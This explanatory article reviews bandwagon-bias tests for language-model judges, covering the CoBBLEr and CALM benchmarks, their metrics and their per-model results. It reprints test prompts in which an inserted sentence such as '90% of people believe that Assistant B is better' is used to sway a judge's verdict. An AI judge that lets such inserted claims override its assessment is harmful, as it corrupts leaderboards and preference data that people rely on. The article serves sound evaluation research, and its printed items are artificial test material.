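# Bandwagon-bias tests for language-model judges

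## How a judge is tested with an inserted majority claim

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate other models' responses. These judges sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the order of the responses. In a bandwagon-bias test, the tester adds a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that most people prefer one of the responses, then checks whether the verdict changes.

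### What LLM judges are for

LLM judges caught on because human ratings of chatbot answers were slow and expensive to collect, and automatic comparison with a reference text worked poorly. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer to compare against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early account of the method, makes both points.

A judge can score each response separately or compare responses. In pairwise judging, it is given one question and two responses and has to name the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function that takes an instruction and a pair of responses and returns one of two labels (some versions of the task also allow a tie). Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, and scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. However, pairwise judging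 can require many comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs per question and twenty make 190.

Judges' verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards and to train new models. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that AlpacaEval uses an LLM such as GPT-4 to compare chatbots, which saves the time and cost of human annotation. For training, a judge can produce preference data by labelling the better response in each pair, and a developer can then train a model towards the preferred responses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists both model evaluation and this "learning from AI feedback" as applications of pairwise judging, and the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that pairwise comparison is the most common format for both. If a judge reacts to something other than the responses, the error ends up in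 the ranking or in the newly trained model.

### The bandwagon effect in people

The bandwagon effect is people's tendency to adopt an opinion or behaviour because others already have. The usual example is voters who drift towards whoever leads the polls. Psychologists explain the effect mainly by people's desire to fit in and their assumption that others may know something they don't.

Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity in the 1950s. He asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines while a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Volunteers who judged the lines alone hardly ever made a mistake, so Asch could attribute the extra mistakes to the group.

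The test for LLM judges keeps Asch's comparison but replaces the group with a one-sentence majority claim. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the bias as a judge's stronger preference for what the majority believes, whether or not the majority is right. This definition leaves open whether a judge that follows a majority is making a mistake.

### The test, step by step

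1. Send the judge the original prompt, which holds the instructions, the question and the two responses. Record the verdict.
2. Add one sentence saying that most people prefer one of the responses, and change nothing else. This sentence is the inserted claim, and the response it favours is the backed response. Send the new prompt as a fresh request, so that the judge does not see its earlier verdict.
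3. Compare the two verdicts, and repeat the whole procedure over some hundreds of pairs.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, print one such prompt in full. The user asks an AI assistant how far it is from Paris. Assistant A answers that an artificial intelligence has no physical location, and Assistant B answers that it isn't sure how far away it is. Under the instructions, the judge must compare the responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation and a verdict, A or B. The instructions also warn against being swayed by the order of the responses, their length or the assistants' names, but include no warning about other people's opinions. The inserted claim appears below the second response: "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question."

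Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose A. Its explanation mentioned the majority claim but dismissed it because popularity does not measure accuracy. This reply is one example of a judge resisting the claim, but measuring how often a judge does so requires many pairs.

### Choices that change the result

The procedure sounds like one test, but it leaves several things open, and researchers have settled them differently.

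The most important choice is which response the claim backs. A claim can lower the judge's accuracy only if it backs the worse response, and it can change the verdict only if the judge would otherwise have picked the other response. For this reason, Lukassen and colleagues always backed the worse response when they reran CALM, Ye and colleagues' benchmark, on newer models. CALM itself does not specify which response the claim should back, though its published example backs the worse one. The labels that determine which response is worse come from public preference datasets, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. Doubtful labels make an accuracy figure unreliable, but they matter much less when comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the claim.

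The effect of response order can also be confused with the effect of the claim. In the data that Ye and colleagues released, the better response always comes first. If the claim always backs the second response, a judge that tends to pick the first will look accurate, and perhaps resistant to the claim. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order so that the better response came first in half of the pairs, while Koo and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

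The position of the inserted sentence varies between tests. Koo and colleagues put it after the two responses but before a last instruction on how to format the answer. In the rerun of CALM, it comes at the end. Ye and colleagues formally treat the claim as a change to the judge's instructions rather than to either response, which makes sense because the responses stay word for word the same. A judge could give more weight to a sentence that reads as part of the instructions than to one that reads as part of the material under review, so a benchmark's placement of the claim is worth checking.

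The tests also differ in the percentage of people said to prefer the named response. Koo and colleagues mostly used 85%, and Lukassen and colleagues used 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Koo and colleagues also tried 0%, which I think is the most useful control of all the variants. A judge that takes the number into account should avoid the named response, but a judge that reacts to any sentence naming a response may still choose it.

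The last choice is whether to send the original prompt, without the claim, a second time. An LLM generates text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. They therefore sent each original prompt twice. Without the repeat, a tester can't separate these random changes from the ones the claim caused.

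### Five measures

For each pair, y is the verdict on the original prompt, y′ is the verdict when the same prompt is sent again, ŷ is the verdict on the prompt with the claim, and b is the backed response. N is the number of pairs, and # means "the number of pairs in which".

| Measure | Formula | Share of verdicts that |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | #(ŷ = b) / N | pick the backed response |
| Flip rate | #(ŷ ≠ y) / N | differ between the original prompt and the prompt with the claim |
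| Robustness rate (RR) | #(ŷ = y) / N = 1 − flip rate | stay the same when the tester adds the claim |
| Consistency rate (CR) | #(y′ = y) / N | stay the same when the tester repeats the original prompt |
| Excess | CR − RR = flip rate − (1 − CR) | change beyond those that repetition changes |

The follow rate takes the least computation because it needs only the prompt with the claim. CoBBLEr, the benchmark of Koo and colleagues, uses this measure. RR and CR come from CALM, by Ye and colleagues, who reported one CR for each dataset. Lukassen and colleagues introduced the excess and computed CR over the same prompts as RR, which the subtraction requires. Testers usually exclude replies without a readable verdict from the count, so careful testers also report the valid response rate, the share of replies with a readable verdict.

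### An invented example

In a made-up example, a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, and the inserted claim always says that most people prefer the worse one. Without the claim, the judge picks the better response in 70 pairs. With the claim, it switches to the worse response in 20 of those 70 pairs and to the better response in 2 of the other 30.

| | With the claim: better response | With the claim: backed (worse) response | Total |
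|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: better response | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Original prompt: worse response | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

In total, 22 verdicts changed, so the flip rate is 22% and RR is 0.78. The judge picked the backed response 48 times, a follow rate of 48%. Accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. If repeating the original prompts without the claim changes 8 verdicts, CR is 0.92 and the excess is 0.92 − 0.78 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

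So the same judge has a "bandwagon score" of 48%, 22%, 0.78 or 14 points, depending on the measure. Counting only the 70 pairs in which the judge could still move towards the claim gives 20 out of 70, or 29%. A high score can also mean different things, since a high RR is good and a high follow rate usually isn't.

The follow rate is the easiest measure to misread. A judge that ignored the claim would still have a follow rate of 30% here, because it picked the worse response 30 times without the claim. If the claim had always backed the better response, the same judge would have had a follow rate of 70%. A follow rate therefore means little unless we know how often the judge picks the backed responses without the claim. This problem disappears if the claim always backs the response the judge rejected without it, because every vote for the backed response is then a flip, and the follow rate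 equals the flip rate.

The flip rate has the opposite weakness because it ignores direction. Suppose 11 verdicts had moved to the backed response and 11 had moved away. The flip rate would again be 22%, but the follow rate would stay at 30% and accuracy at 70%. Subtracting the 8 chance flips doesn't help, because the remaining count doesn't show which way the verdicts moved either.

Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess can understate the claim's effect but not overstate it, assuming that chance changes as many verdicts on the prompts with the claim as on a plain repeat. Let q be the share of verdicts that the claim alone would change, r the share that chance changes (so r = 1 − CR), and s the share on which both act. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice returns to its original value, so the flip rate is q + r − 2s. Subtracting r leaves an excess of q − 2s,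 which can never be larger than q.

If chance and the claim also act independently, s equals q × r, and the excess becomes q × (2CR − 1). In the invented example, q is then 0.14 / 0.84, so the claim would have changed about 17 verdicts rather than 14. Lukassen and colleagues chose not to apply this correction, partly because chance and the claim probably don't act independently, since both may tend to change verdicts in close cases. The correction would make no difference for a judge that repeats every verdict. For the least consistent judge they tested, with a CR of about 0.91, the uncorrected excess would be about 18% too low under independence.

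## CoBBLEr: how often judges side with the response that "85% of people" prefer

CoBBLEr (Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators) is an early benchmark by Koo and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and the writing-software company Grammarly, first released in September 2023. Its bandwagon score comes only from prompts that contain a majority claim, so it is not directly comparable to a flip rate or a robustness rate. The benchmark also measures five other biases, such as a preference for the first response or for the judge's own writing. The results below come from the final version of August 2024, in which Mistral and OLMo replaced two weaker models.

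### Fifty questions and sixteen judges

Half of the 50 questions come from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half come from the StrategyQA part of BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. These questions take a few steps of reasoning. One is whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre, who was born about 300 years after her death. Every question has a reference answer, which for ELI5 is the reply that Reddit users rated highest.

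Sixteen models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and open models with only 7 billion parameters, answered all the questions and then judged the responses. A judge therefore sometimes compared its own response with another model's, but the prompt called the two responses only "System Star" and "System Square". All the judges except Llama 2 compared responses from fifteen models, which make 105 pairs per question, or 5,250 pairs over 50 questions. Llama 2 was added late and judged all 120 pairs per question that sixteen models make. Each judge compared each pair twice, giving about 10,500 verdicts per judge for each bias.

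Koo and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1.0, higher than CALM's 0.7. They don't report rerunning any prompt unchanged, so CoBBLEr has no equivalent of CALM's consistency rate.

### The prompt

The prompt begins with "Which system's response is more coherent considering the reference and instruction?" Coherence here covers both correctness and how well the response fits the question and the reference answer. The question, the reference answer and the two responses follow. The inserted claim, "85% of people believe that System Star is better," comes after the responses. The last lines instruct the judge to reply in the form "System _ is better" without explanation.

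The 85% figure is made up. The judge can check the responses against a reference answer, which makes other people's opinions mostly unnecessary. However, it has to answer immediately and can't explain its reasoning first, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

### Why a judge that ignores the claim should score 0

Koo and colleagues count a judge as influenced if it chooses the system named in the statistic. They expect an unbiased judge to do this about 25% of the time, a threshold they calculated by choosing responses at random.

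These statements don't fit together if each verdict counts separately. Koo and colleagues explain in the 2023 version that the judge sees each pair twice, with the claim attached to each response in turn. A judge that ignored the claim and always picked the response it rated higher would agree with the claim in one of the two prompts, or 50% of the time. A judge that picked at random would also agree 50% of the time.

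The 25% makes sense if CoBBLEr counts pairs instead, and a pair counts only when the judge follows the claim both times. Each pair then has four possible outcomes:

| Verdict when the claim backs Star | Verdict when the claim backs Square | What the judge did | Counts as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Square | Followed the claim both times | Yes |
| Star | Star | Stayed with Star | No |
| Square | Square | Stayed with Square | No |
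| Square | Star | Went against the claim both times | No |

A judge that chooses at random produces each outcome a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.25. A judge that decides by content alone keeps choosing the same response and scores 0. On this reading, an unbiased judge should not be expected to score 0.25.

The paper never states this rule, so it remains an inference that only the released code could confirm, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. GPT-4 scored 0.0. If single verdicts counted, GPT-4 would have had to pick the response that the claim didn't support every time, switching its choice on every pair. In a version of the test with human workers, Koo and colleagues divided each worker's number of biased pairs by 15, the number of different pairs the worker saw, although the worker made 30 comparisons.

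A later reimplementation uses the same rule. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the benchmark at Kyoto University and describe their method as consistent with the original. Their formula, put into the terms used here, is:

score = P(the judge picks Star when the claim backs Star *and* picks Square when the claim backs Square)

CoBBLEr gives a score of 0 for a judge unaffected by the claim that 85% of people prefer one response, and 0.25 for a judge that chooses at random.

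### What chance can and can't produce

The threshold is still useful, because 0.25 is the highest expected score for a judge that ignores the claim. Suppose such a judge picks Star with probability p whenever it sees a certain pair. It will seem to follow the claim both times with probability p × (1 − p). This is 0 if the judge always gives the same verdict, 0.09 if p is 0.9, and at most 0.25, when p is 0.5.

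A score well above 0.25 is therefore good evidence that the claim had an effect. A score between 0 and 0.25 could reflect a small effect or noise. Chance should make the judge go against the claim both times as often as it makes the judge side with it both times, so subtracting the pairs where the judge went against it would remove the noise from the score. Koo and colleagues don't report the number of those pairs.

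This calculation assumes the two responses stay in the same order in both prompts. If the order changed along with the claim, a judge that always picked the first response could appear to follow every claim. Koo and colleagues write that they ran each pair "in both arrangements", which leaves unclear whether the order stayed fixed in the bandwagon test. GPT-4's results suggest it did. In CoBBLEr's order test, which has no majority claim, GPT-4 chose the first response in both orders for 17% of pairs and the second response in both orders for 6%. If the order and the claim had changed together in the bandwagon test, at least some of those pairs should have counted as biased, and GPT-4 would have scored above 0.

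The order test uses the same kind of pairs and nearly the same prompt, but without the claim that 85% of people prefer one response. Its verdicts could have been compared with those in the bandwagon test, but Koo and colleagues don't report how often the claim changed a judge's verdict.

The score gives some information about flips, because if a judge follows the claim both times, one of the claims must have backed the response it would otherwise have rejected. Leaving chance aside, every pair counted as biased therefore includes one flip, so the score is similar to a flip rate measured with claims that always oppose the judge's own choice.

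It is also stricter than the ordinary follow rate, which counts each verdict separately. If a judge never went against both claims on the same pair, a score of 0.86 would mean that it followed both claims on 86% of pairs and one claim on each of the rest, for a follow rate of 93%. Under the same condition, a judge that scored 0 would have a follow rate of 50%.

### Results for the sixteen judges

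Ten of the sixteen judges scored above 0.70. The count in the paper's text is 11 of 15, which doesn't match its table. The scores below are for the 85% claim and a different test in which the extra sentence was irrelevant.

| Judge | 85% claim | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MPT | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.14 |
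| Baize | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Falcon | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Koala | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA | 0.0 | 0.01 |

For most of these judges, the effect is far too large to be chance. On the reading above, ChatGPT followed the claim both when it backed Star and when it backed Square in 86% of pairs, and MPT did so in 95%. Even Mistral scored 0.54, more than twice the score expected from a random judge.

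GPT-4 is the clear exception. Its score of 0.0 means that it almost never followed the claim in both directions. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 ignored the claim, because a judge that consistently chose against the claim would also score 0. LLaMA, Llama 2 and Koala also scored low, but their scores mean little because most of their replies in this test had no readable verdict. OLMo's high score has the same problem.

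The bandwagon scores have no error bars, because Koo and colleagues ran significance tests only for the order bias. If the 5,250 pairs were independent, the standard error would be below one percentage point, but they all come from the same 50 questions, and each response appears in at least 14 pairs.

Sumita and colleagues reran the test and measured 0.524 for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the early ChatGPT, while Koo and colleagues measured 0.86 for ChatGPT. Both are well above 0.25, but the gap is large for what should be the same test of similar models. The wording of the claim may explain part of the gap, since Sumita and colleagues' example says 80% of people prefer a response, rather than 85%. The groups may also have used different releases of the model. I wouldn't treat either number as a stable property of ChatGPT.

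### The sentence about apples and oranges

The irrelevant sentence comes from CoBBLEr's test of attentional bias. Koo and colleagues replaced the majority claim with a remark about one of the systems, such as that it likes to eat apples and oranges or plays a lot of soccer and basketball. They again named each system in turn. They designed this to test distraction, but it also works as a control for the bandwagon test, because both sentences name a system and only the bandwagon sentence includes a claim about what people prefer.

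ChatGPT's score was 0.86 with the majority claim and 0.06 with the irrelevant sentence. Cohere's and Mistral's scores dropped similarly, so the claim about other people's preferences evidently influenced these three judges. Vicuna scored nearly the same on both tests, and Alpaca and OpenAssistant scored somewhat higher with the irrelevant sentence. These last three may have favored a system simply because the sentence mentioned it and not the other, in which case "bandwagon effect" doesn't describe their behavior well.

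The ban on ties may also have contributed. Koo and colleagues reran the order test on eight judges with "Tie" as a third option. Vicuna declared a tie 99% of the time, Alpaca 95% and InstructGPT 88%, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT almost never did. If the first three judges had no real preference between most responses, forcing them to choose would have left them open to any hint in the prompt. However, they may have just copied the word "Tie" from the instructions. Koo and colleagues did not offer ties in the bandwagon test, so their results can't show whether the ban mattered.

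### Changing the percentage

Koo and colleagues also ran the bandwagon test with other percentages, using eight of the judges to save computing time. In one variant, they told the judges that 0% of people prefer the named system. In another, they drew the percentage at random between 50 and 85.

| Judge | 85% | Random, 50–85% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
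| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

A judge that takes the number into account should score 0 in the 0% variant. ChatGPT and Cohere fell to 0.0. Vicuna hardly moved, at 0.79, and InstructGPT and Alpaca still picked the supposedly unpopular system both times in more than half of the pairs. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna reacted to the wording about people thinking a system is better, not to the number.

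A score of 0 could mean that ChatGPT ignored the 0% claim and stayed with the response it liked, or that it followed the claim and switched to the other system each time. To distinguish the two, we would need to know how often it chose against the named system in both prompts.

The variant may also differ from the main claim in more than the number. Koo and colleagues print it as "0% of people prefer" the system, whereas the main claim is that people "believe" the system "is better". If they did change the verb too, that could explain some of the difference between the scores. It seems unlikely to account for a fall from 0.86 to 0.0, but it could matter for smaller changes such as Alpaca's.

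With random percentages, most of the scores stayed high. The scores of ChatGPT and Cohere, which fell to 0.0 in the 0% variant, also fell the most here, by 16 and 17 points. This is consistent with those judges giving the number some weight. Vicuna's score rose by 15 points, although the claims were weaker on average. GPT-4's rose to 0.06, which a judge ignoring the claim could easily get by chance.

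Koo and colleagues report one score per judge for the whole range, so their results don't show whether a claim of 80% sways judges more than one of 60%. The lowest percentage in the range, 50%, doesn't indicate which system is more popular, so a judge that picks System Star after being told that 50% of people prefer it isn't following a majority.

### How people did on the same test

Koo and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers are paid for short tasks. They picked 25 of the 50 questions and drew 15 random pairs of responses for each. Workers saw every pair twice, once with a note below the responses that 85% of people believed System A was better, and once with the same note about System B. Much like the LLM judges, they had to choose the response that better fitted the question and the reference answer.

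Three workers took each question, so 75 people made 2,250 comparisons. All had completed more than 10,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 97%, and had passed a short qualification round. Each earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons.

The workers scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.81 for Vicuna, the judge listed beside them in the paper's table. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are also biased, but less so than LLM judges on average. The workers scored well above 0.25, so people who could read the reference answer for themselves seem to have followed an invented majority fairly often.

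The gap between workers and judges looks wider with Vicuna than with some other judges. Mistral scored 0.54, not far above the workers' 0.47, and GPT-4 scored 0.0. Eleven of the sixteen judges scored higher than the workers and five scored lower, though of those five only GPT-4 and Falcon usually gave a readable verdict in this test. In the 2023 version, Koo and colleagues compared the workers' score with the averages for three size groups of judges, all of which were higher. They left out the group with roughly 40 to 70 billion parameters, whose scores in the same paper average 0.285. Unreadable replies from LLaMA and Llama 2 pull that average down, so it isn't a sound comparison either, but it weakens the claim that people were less affected than models of every size.

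The conditions also differed in ways that could affect the human score. Workers saw both versions of a pair in the same set of 30 comparisons, whereas an LLM judge has no memory of pairs it has already seen. Any worker who noticed that 85% of people supposedly preferred System A in one version and System B in the other had good reason to ignore the notes from then on. This would make people look more resistant than if they saw each pair only once. The pay, about eight cents per comparison, could have had the opposite effect, because a worker in a hurry could save time by choosing whichever system the note named.

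## CALM: how often a majority claim changes the verdict

Unlike CoBBLEr, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) also records which response the judge picks without a majority claim. Ye and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The bandwagon test is one of twelve, and others cover response order, length, emotional tone and fake citations.

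### Three verdicts for each pair

In CALM, the consistency rate (CR) is the share of a judge's verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated, and the robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same when the majority claim is added. Ye and colleagues treat any change after the claim is added as a sign of bias, so their ideal judge has an RR of 1. Because some verdicts change by chance at a temperature of 0.7, a more realistic target for a judge's RR is its own CR.

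The prompt also differs from CoBBLEr's. The judge gets no reference answer, and it writes a short explanation before choosing A or B. The inserted claim is that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people believe one of the assistants is better. Ye and colleagues write that they put this claim in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds standing instructions. Their printed template has it on the last line, directly after the second response. The whole template begins with a "System" label, so both descriptions may be true, but anyone repeating the test has to choose where to put the claim.

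### Preference pairs from five datasets

The responses come from public datasets for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Ye and colleagues took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and kept 439 after filtering. One dataset is about truthfulness, one about Python programming and one about role play, some of it sexual. The other two contain more general tasks. In one pair that Lukassen and colleagues reprint, the user asks for a brief sentence. The preferred response reaches "The cat jumped on the table" in four steps, and the rejected one asks what the task is.

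According to CALM's overview, the bandwagon test used only 150 of the 439 pairs. The overview doesn't identify them, and Lukassen and colleagues couldn't work out which they were, so they used all 439 in their rerun.

CALM also has maths and science questions, but Ye and colleagues did not use them for the bandwagon test. On those questions, the judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts, compared with 86 to 93% on the preference pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs are more open to bias because their responses are closer in quality. The bandwagon results therefore apply to fairly close decisions, and a majority claim might change far fewer verdicts when one response is clearly better.

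### Results for the six judges

Ye and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2-72B. "ChatGPT" in their results is GPT-3.5 Turbo. RR and CR below come from their paper, and the flip rate and the excess (CR minus RR) are calculated from those two columns.

| Judge | RR | Flip rate | CR | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
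| GPT-4o | 0.791 | 20.9% | 0.925 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2 | 0.710 | 29.0% | 0.904 | 19.4 |
| GLM-4 | 0.690 | 31.0% | 0.884 | 19.4 |
| ChatGPT | 0.688 | 31.2% | 0.906 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.638 | 36.2% | 0.856 | 21.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.610 | 39.0% | 0.915 | 30.5 |

All six judges changed more verdicts when the prompt contained the claim than when they saw the original prompt again, but chance explains a good part of the flips. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.4% of its verdicts on a plain repeat, which is 40% of its flip rate with the claim. Its RR is five points below ChatGPT's, but both judges' flip rates with the claim exceed their plain-repeat rates by the same amount. If chance and the claim acted independently, the corrected effects would be about 31 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 27 for ChatGPT, so how the two rank depends on the calculation.

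Ye and colleagues give no margins of error. Each RR in the table is an average over the four percentages on the same pairs, so the standard error for Claude-3.5 is roughly 2 to 4 points. The excess differs by 17 points between GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, which is too large to dismiss as noise, but the gaps of two or three points among the other four judges could be noise.

### The consistency rate may cover different pairs

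The CR for the preference dataset probably covers all 439 pairs, while the bandwagon RR covers about 150. If those 150 pairs were more evenly matched than average, more of their verdicts would change by chance, and the excess would overstate the effect of the claim.

With a CR of 0.915 over 439 pairs, Claude-3.5 changed about 37 verdicts on the repeat. In the worst case, all 37 were among the 150 bandwagon pairs. Chance would then have changed 25% of the verdicts there, and Claude-3.5's excess would be about 14 points instead of 30.5. The same assumption would eliminate GPT-4o's excess. Such an uneven split is very unlikely, but the possibility makes GPT-4o's result less secure than Claude-3.5's, which would still show an excess.

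### Claude-3.5 resisted everything else

Claude-3.5's last place is surprising because Ye and colleagues found it the most resistant judge overall. Of CALM's five other robustness tests on the preference pairs, Claude-3.5 had the highest RR in four and missed first place in the fifth by 0.002. It kept 83% of its verdicts when the responses swapped places and 87% when one response included a fake citation, but only 61% when the prompt included a majority claim. A judge with a good average over many biases can still have a serious weakness in one.

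Two of the other tests also add a sentence about one of the assistants, so they are useful controls. In the distraction test, the prompt ends with a remark that one assistant loves eating pasta and enjoys trying foreign desserts. In the diversity test, it ends with a note about one assistant's identity, such as being a refugee or a Muslim.

| Judge | RR with majority claim | RR with pasta remark | RR with identity note |
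|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.826 |
| GLM-4 | 0.690 | 0.814 | 0.788 |
| ChatGPT | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.638 | 0.729 | 0.855 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.610 | 0.878 | 0.914 |

Claude-3.5 changed 39% of its verdicts with the majority claim and 12% with the pasta remark, so it reacted to what the claim said. GPT-4o changed 21% with either sentence, so its bandwagon result gives little reason to think that majority opinion swayed it more than any other addition to the prompt would have. The same goes for ChatGPT, which changed slightly more verdicts after an identity note than after a majority claim.

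The comparison is imperfect because Ye and colleagues ran the pasta test on all 439 pairs and made the remark about each assistant in turn. The pasta remark could also have changed GPT-4o's verdicts in both directions while the claim moved most of them towards the backed response. Accuracy with and without the claim would have helped to settle this, but Ye and colleagues don't report it for the bandwagon test.

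### Changing the percentage made little difference

Ye and colleagues found no pattern of larger claimed majorities moving judges more. If judges treated the claim as evidence, a majority of 90% should move them more than one of 60%.

| Judge | RR at 60% | RR at 70% | RR at 80% | RR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.718 |
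| GLM-4 | 0.703 | 0.676 | 0.664 | 0.716 |
| ChatGPT | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.662 | 0.623 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.613 | 0.638 | 0.627 |

Averaged over the six judges, RR rises slightly, from 0.68 at 60% to 0.70 at 90%, although a larger majority would be expected to lower it. Claude-3.5 has the widest range and changed the most verdicts, 44% (an RR of 0.563), when the claimed majority was smallest. Each figure is based on about 150 pairs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Some figures, including 0.563, can't come from exactly 150 pairs, so Ye and colleagues probably left out a few replies.

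The judges may have responded only to the claim that most people preferred one response, which both 60% and 90% imply. They may also have responded to any sentence that called one response better, whatever the percentage. A control like CoBBLEr's 0% claim would help to separate these explanations, but CALM has none.

### The response that the claim backs

Ye and colleagues don't specify which response the claim backed, so we also don't know how many verdicts it could have changed. If it backed the better and the worse response equally often, it opposed the judge's original choice in about half the pairs. A judge that always followed the claim would then change only about 50% of its verdicts, and Claude-3.5's excess of 30.5 points would be close to two thirds of the maximum.

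If the claim always backed the worse response, a judge that always followed it would flip every pair in which it had first picked the better one. A more accurate judge would therefore have more verdicts that the claim could change. In a separate CALM test, in which the judges solved the user's question themselves before comparing the responses, Claude-3.5 picked the better response in 74.5% of pairs and ChatGPT in 56.0%. If each judge was as accurate on the original bandwagon prompts as in this test, and every flip beyond chance went from the better response to the worse, the claim reversed 41% of Claude-3.5's correct verdicts and 39% of ChatGPT's. On these assumptions, the two judges were about equally easy to sway, and Claude-3.5 looked worse mainly because more of its initial verdicts were correct.

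### The better response always comes first

Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM's released data always puts the better response first, which adds to this uncertainty. A majority claim for the worse response is therefore always a claim for Assistant B.

A fixed order doesn't cause flips by itself, since the judge sees the same order with and without the claim. It does affect how many flips the claim can cause. Imagine 100 pairs in which a judge is sure of the better response in 60 and undecided in 40, and suppose that the claim can sway it only when it is undecided:

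- A judge without a position preference picks each response in about half of the 40 close pairs. If it follows the claim in all of them, it changes 20 verdicts.
- A judge that prefers the first response starts with the better one in all 40. It changes 40 verdicts if the claim outweighs the position preference, and none if it doesn't.
- A judge that prefers the second response already agrees with the claim in all 40, so it changes none.

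All of these judges follow the claimed majority in every close pair, except the one whose position preference outweighs the claim, but their flip rates range from 0 to 40%. If the better response came first in only half of the pairs, the judges with a position preference would initially choose the better response in some close pairs and the worse one in others. Shuffling the order of the responses therefore makes such extreme rates less likely, although position still influences individual verdicts.

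In CALM's position test, ChatGPT chose a different response in 43% of pairs when the two responses swapped places, while the other five judges did so in 17 to 24%. ChatGPT's bandwagon result is therefore the hardest to interpret, since the fixed order may have affected it most. Claude-3.5 had the smallest position effect, so the fixed order is unlikely to explain its many flips in the bandwagon test.

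The judges may not have seen the responses in the order of the released file. Ye and colleagues could have shuffled them while running the test, but their paper doesn't mention shuffling.

### One flip in detail

Ye and colleagues give one full example of a changed verdict. A user asks two assistants to describe the taste of freshly baked bread, and GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers. Assistant A replies that as an AI it can't taste, then gives a short description. Assistant B gives a longer one that mentions butter and the smell filling the kitchen. The dataset labels A as the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo chose A on the original prompt, and B when the prompt claimed that 70% of people preferred B. Its second explanation included the claim that "many people would agree" that B was more detailed, and listed "general consensus" as one of the reasons for the verdict.

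GPT-4-Turbo preferred the longer description in both explanations, and only the letter of its verdict changed. In the first explanation, it swapped the labels, praising "Assistant A" for mentioning the butter and the smell and criticising "Assistant B" for the needless disclaimer about being unable to taste. This is therefore not a clear case of following the crowd.

GPT-4-Turbo may have confused the labels in its first reply, or the responses may have been in the opposite order then. If the order did change along with the claim, the flip isn't evidence that the majority claim had an effect. We can't tell from one example how often this happened across the dataset, but RR counts any change of letter as a changed verdict. A tester can catch such cases by reading a sample of the explanations.

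A flip isn't always a mistake. In this pair, many readers would probably prefer the longer description of bread, even though the dataset labels it as worse.

### Asking judges to find the claim

Ye and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a biased prompt when asked to look for bias. They gave a judging prompt to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5, the two judges with the lowest bandwagon RR, told them it was part of a bias test, and described eight kinds of bias. Each model had to name the kind it found, list several if it was very sure of more than one, or answer that there was none.

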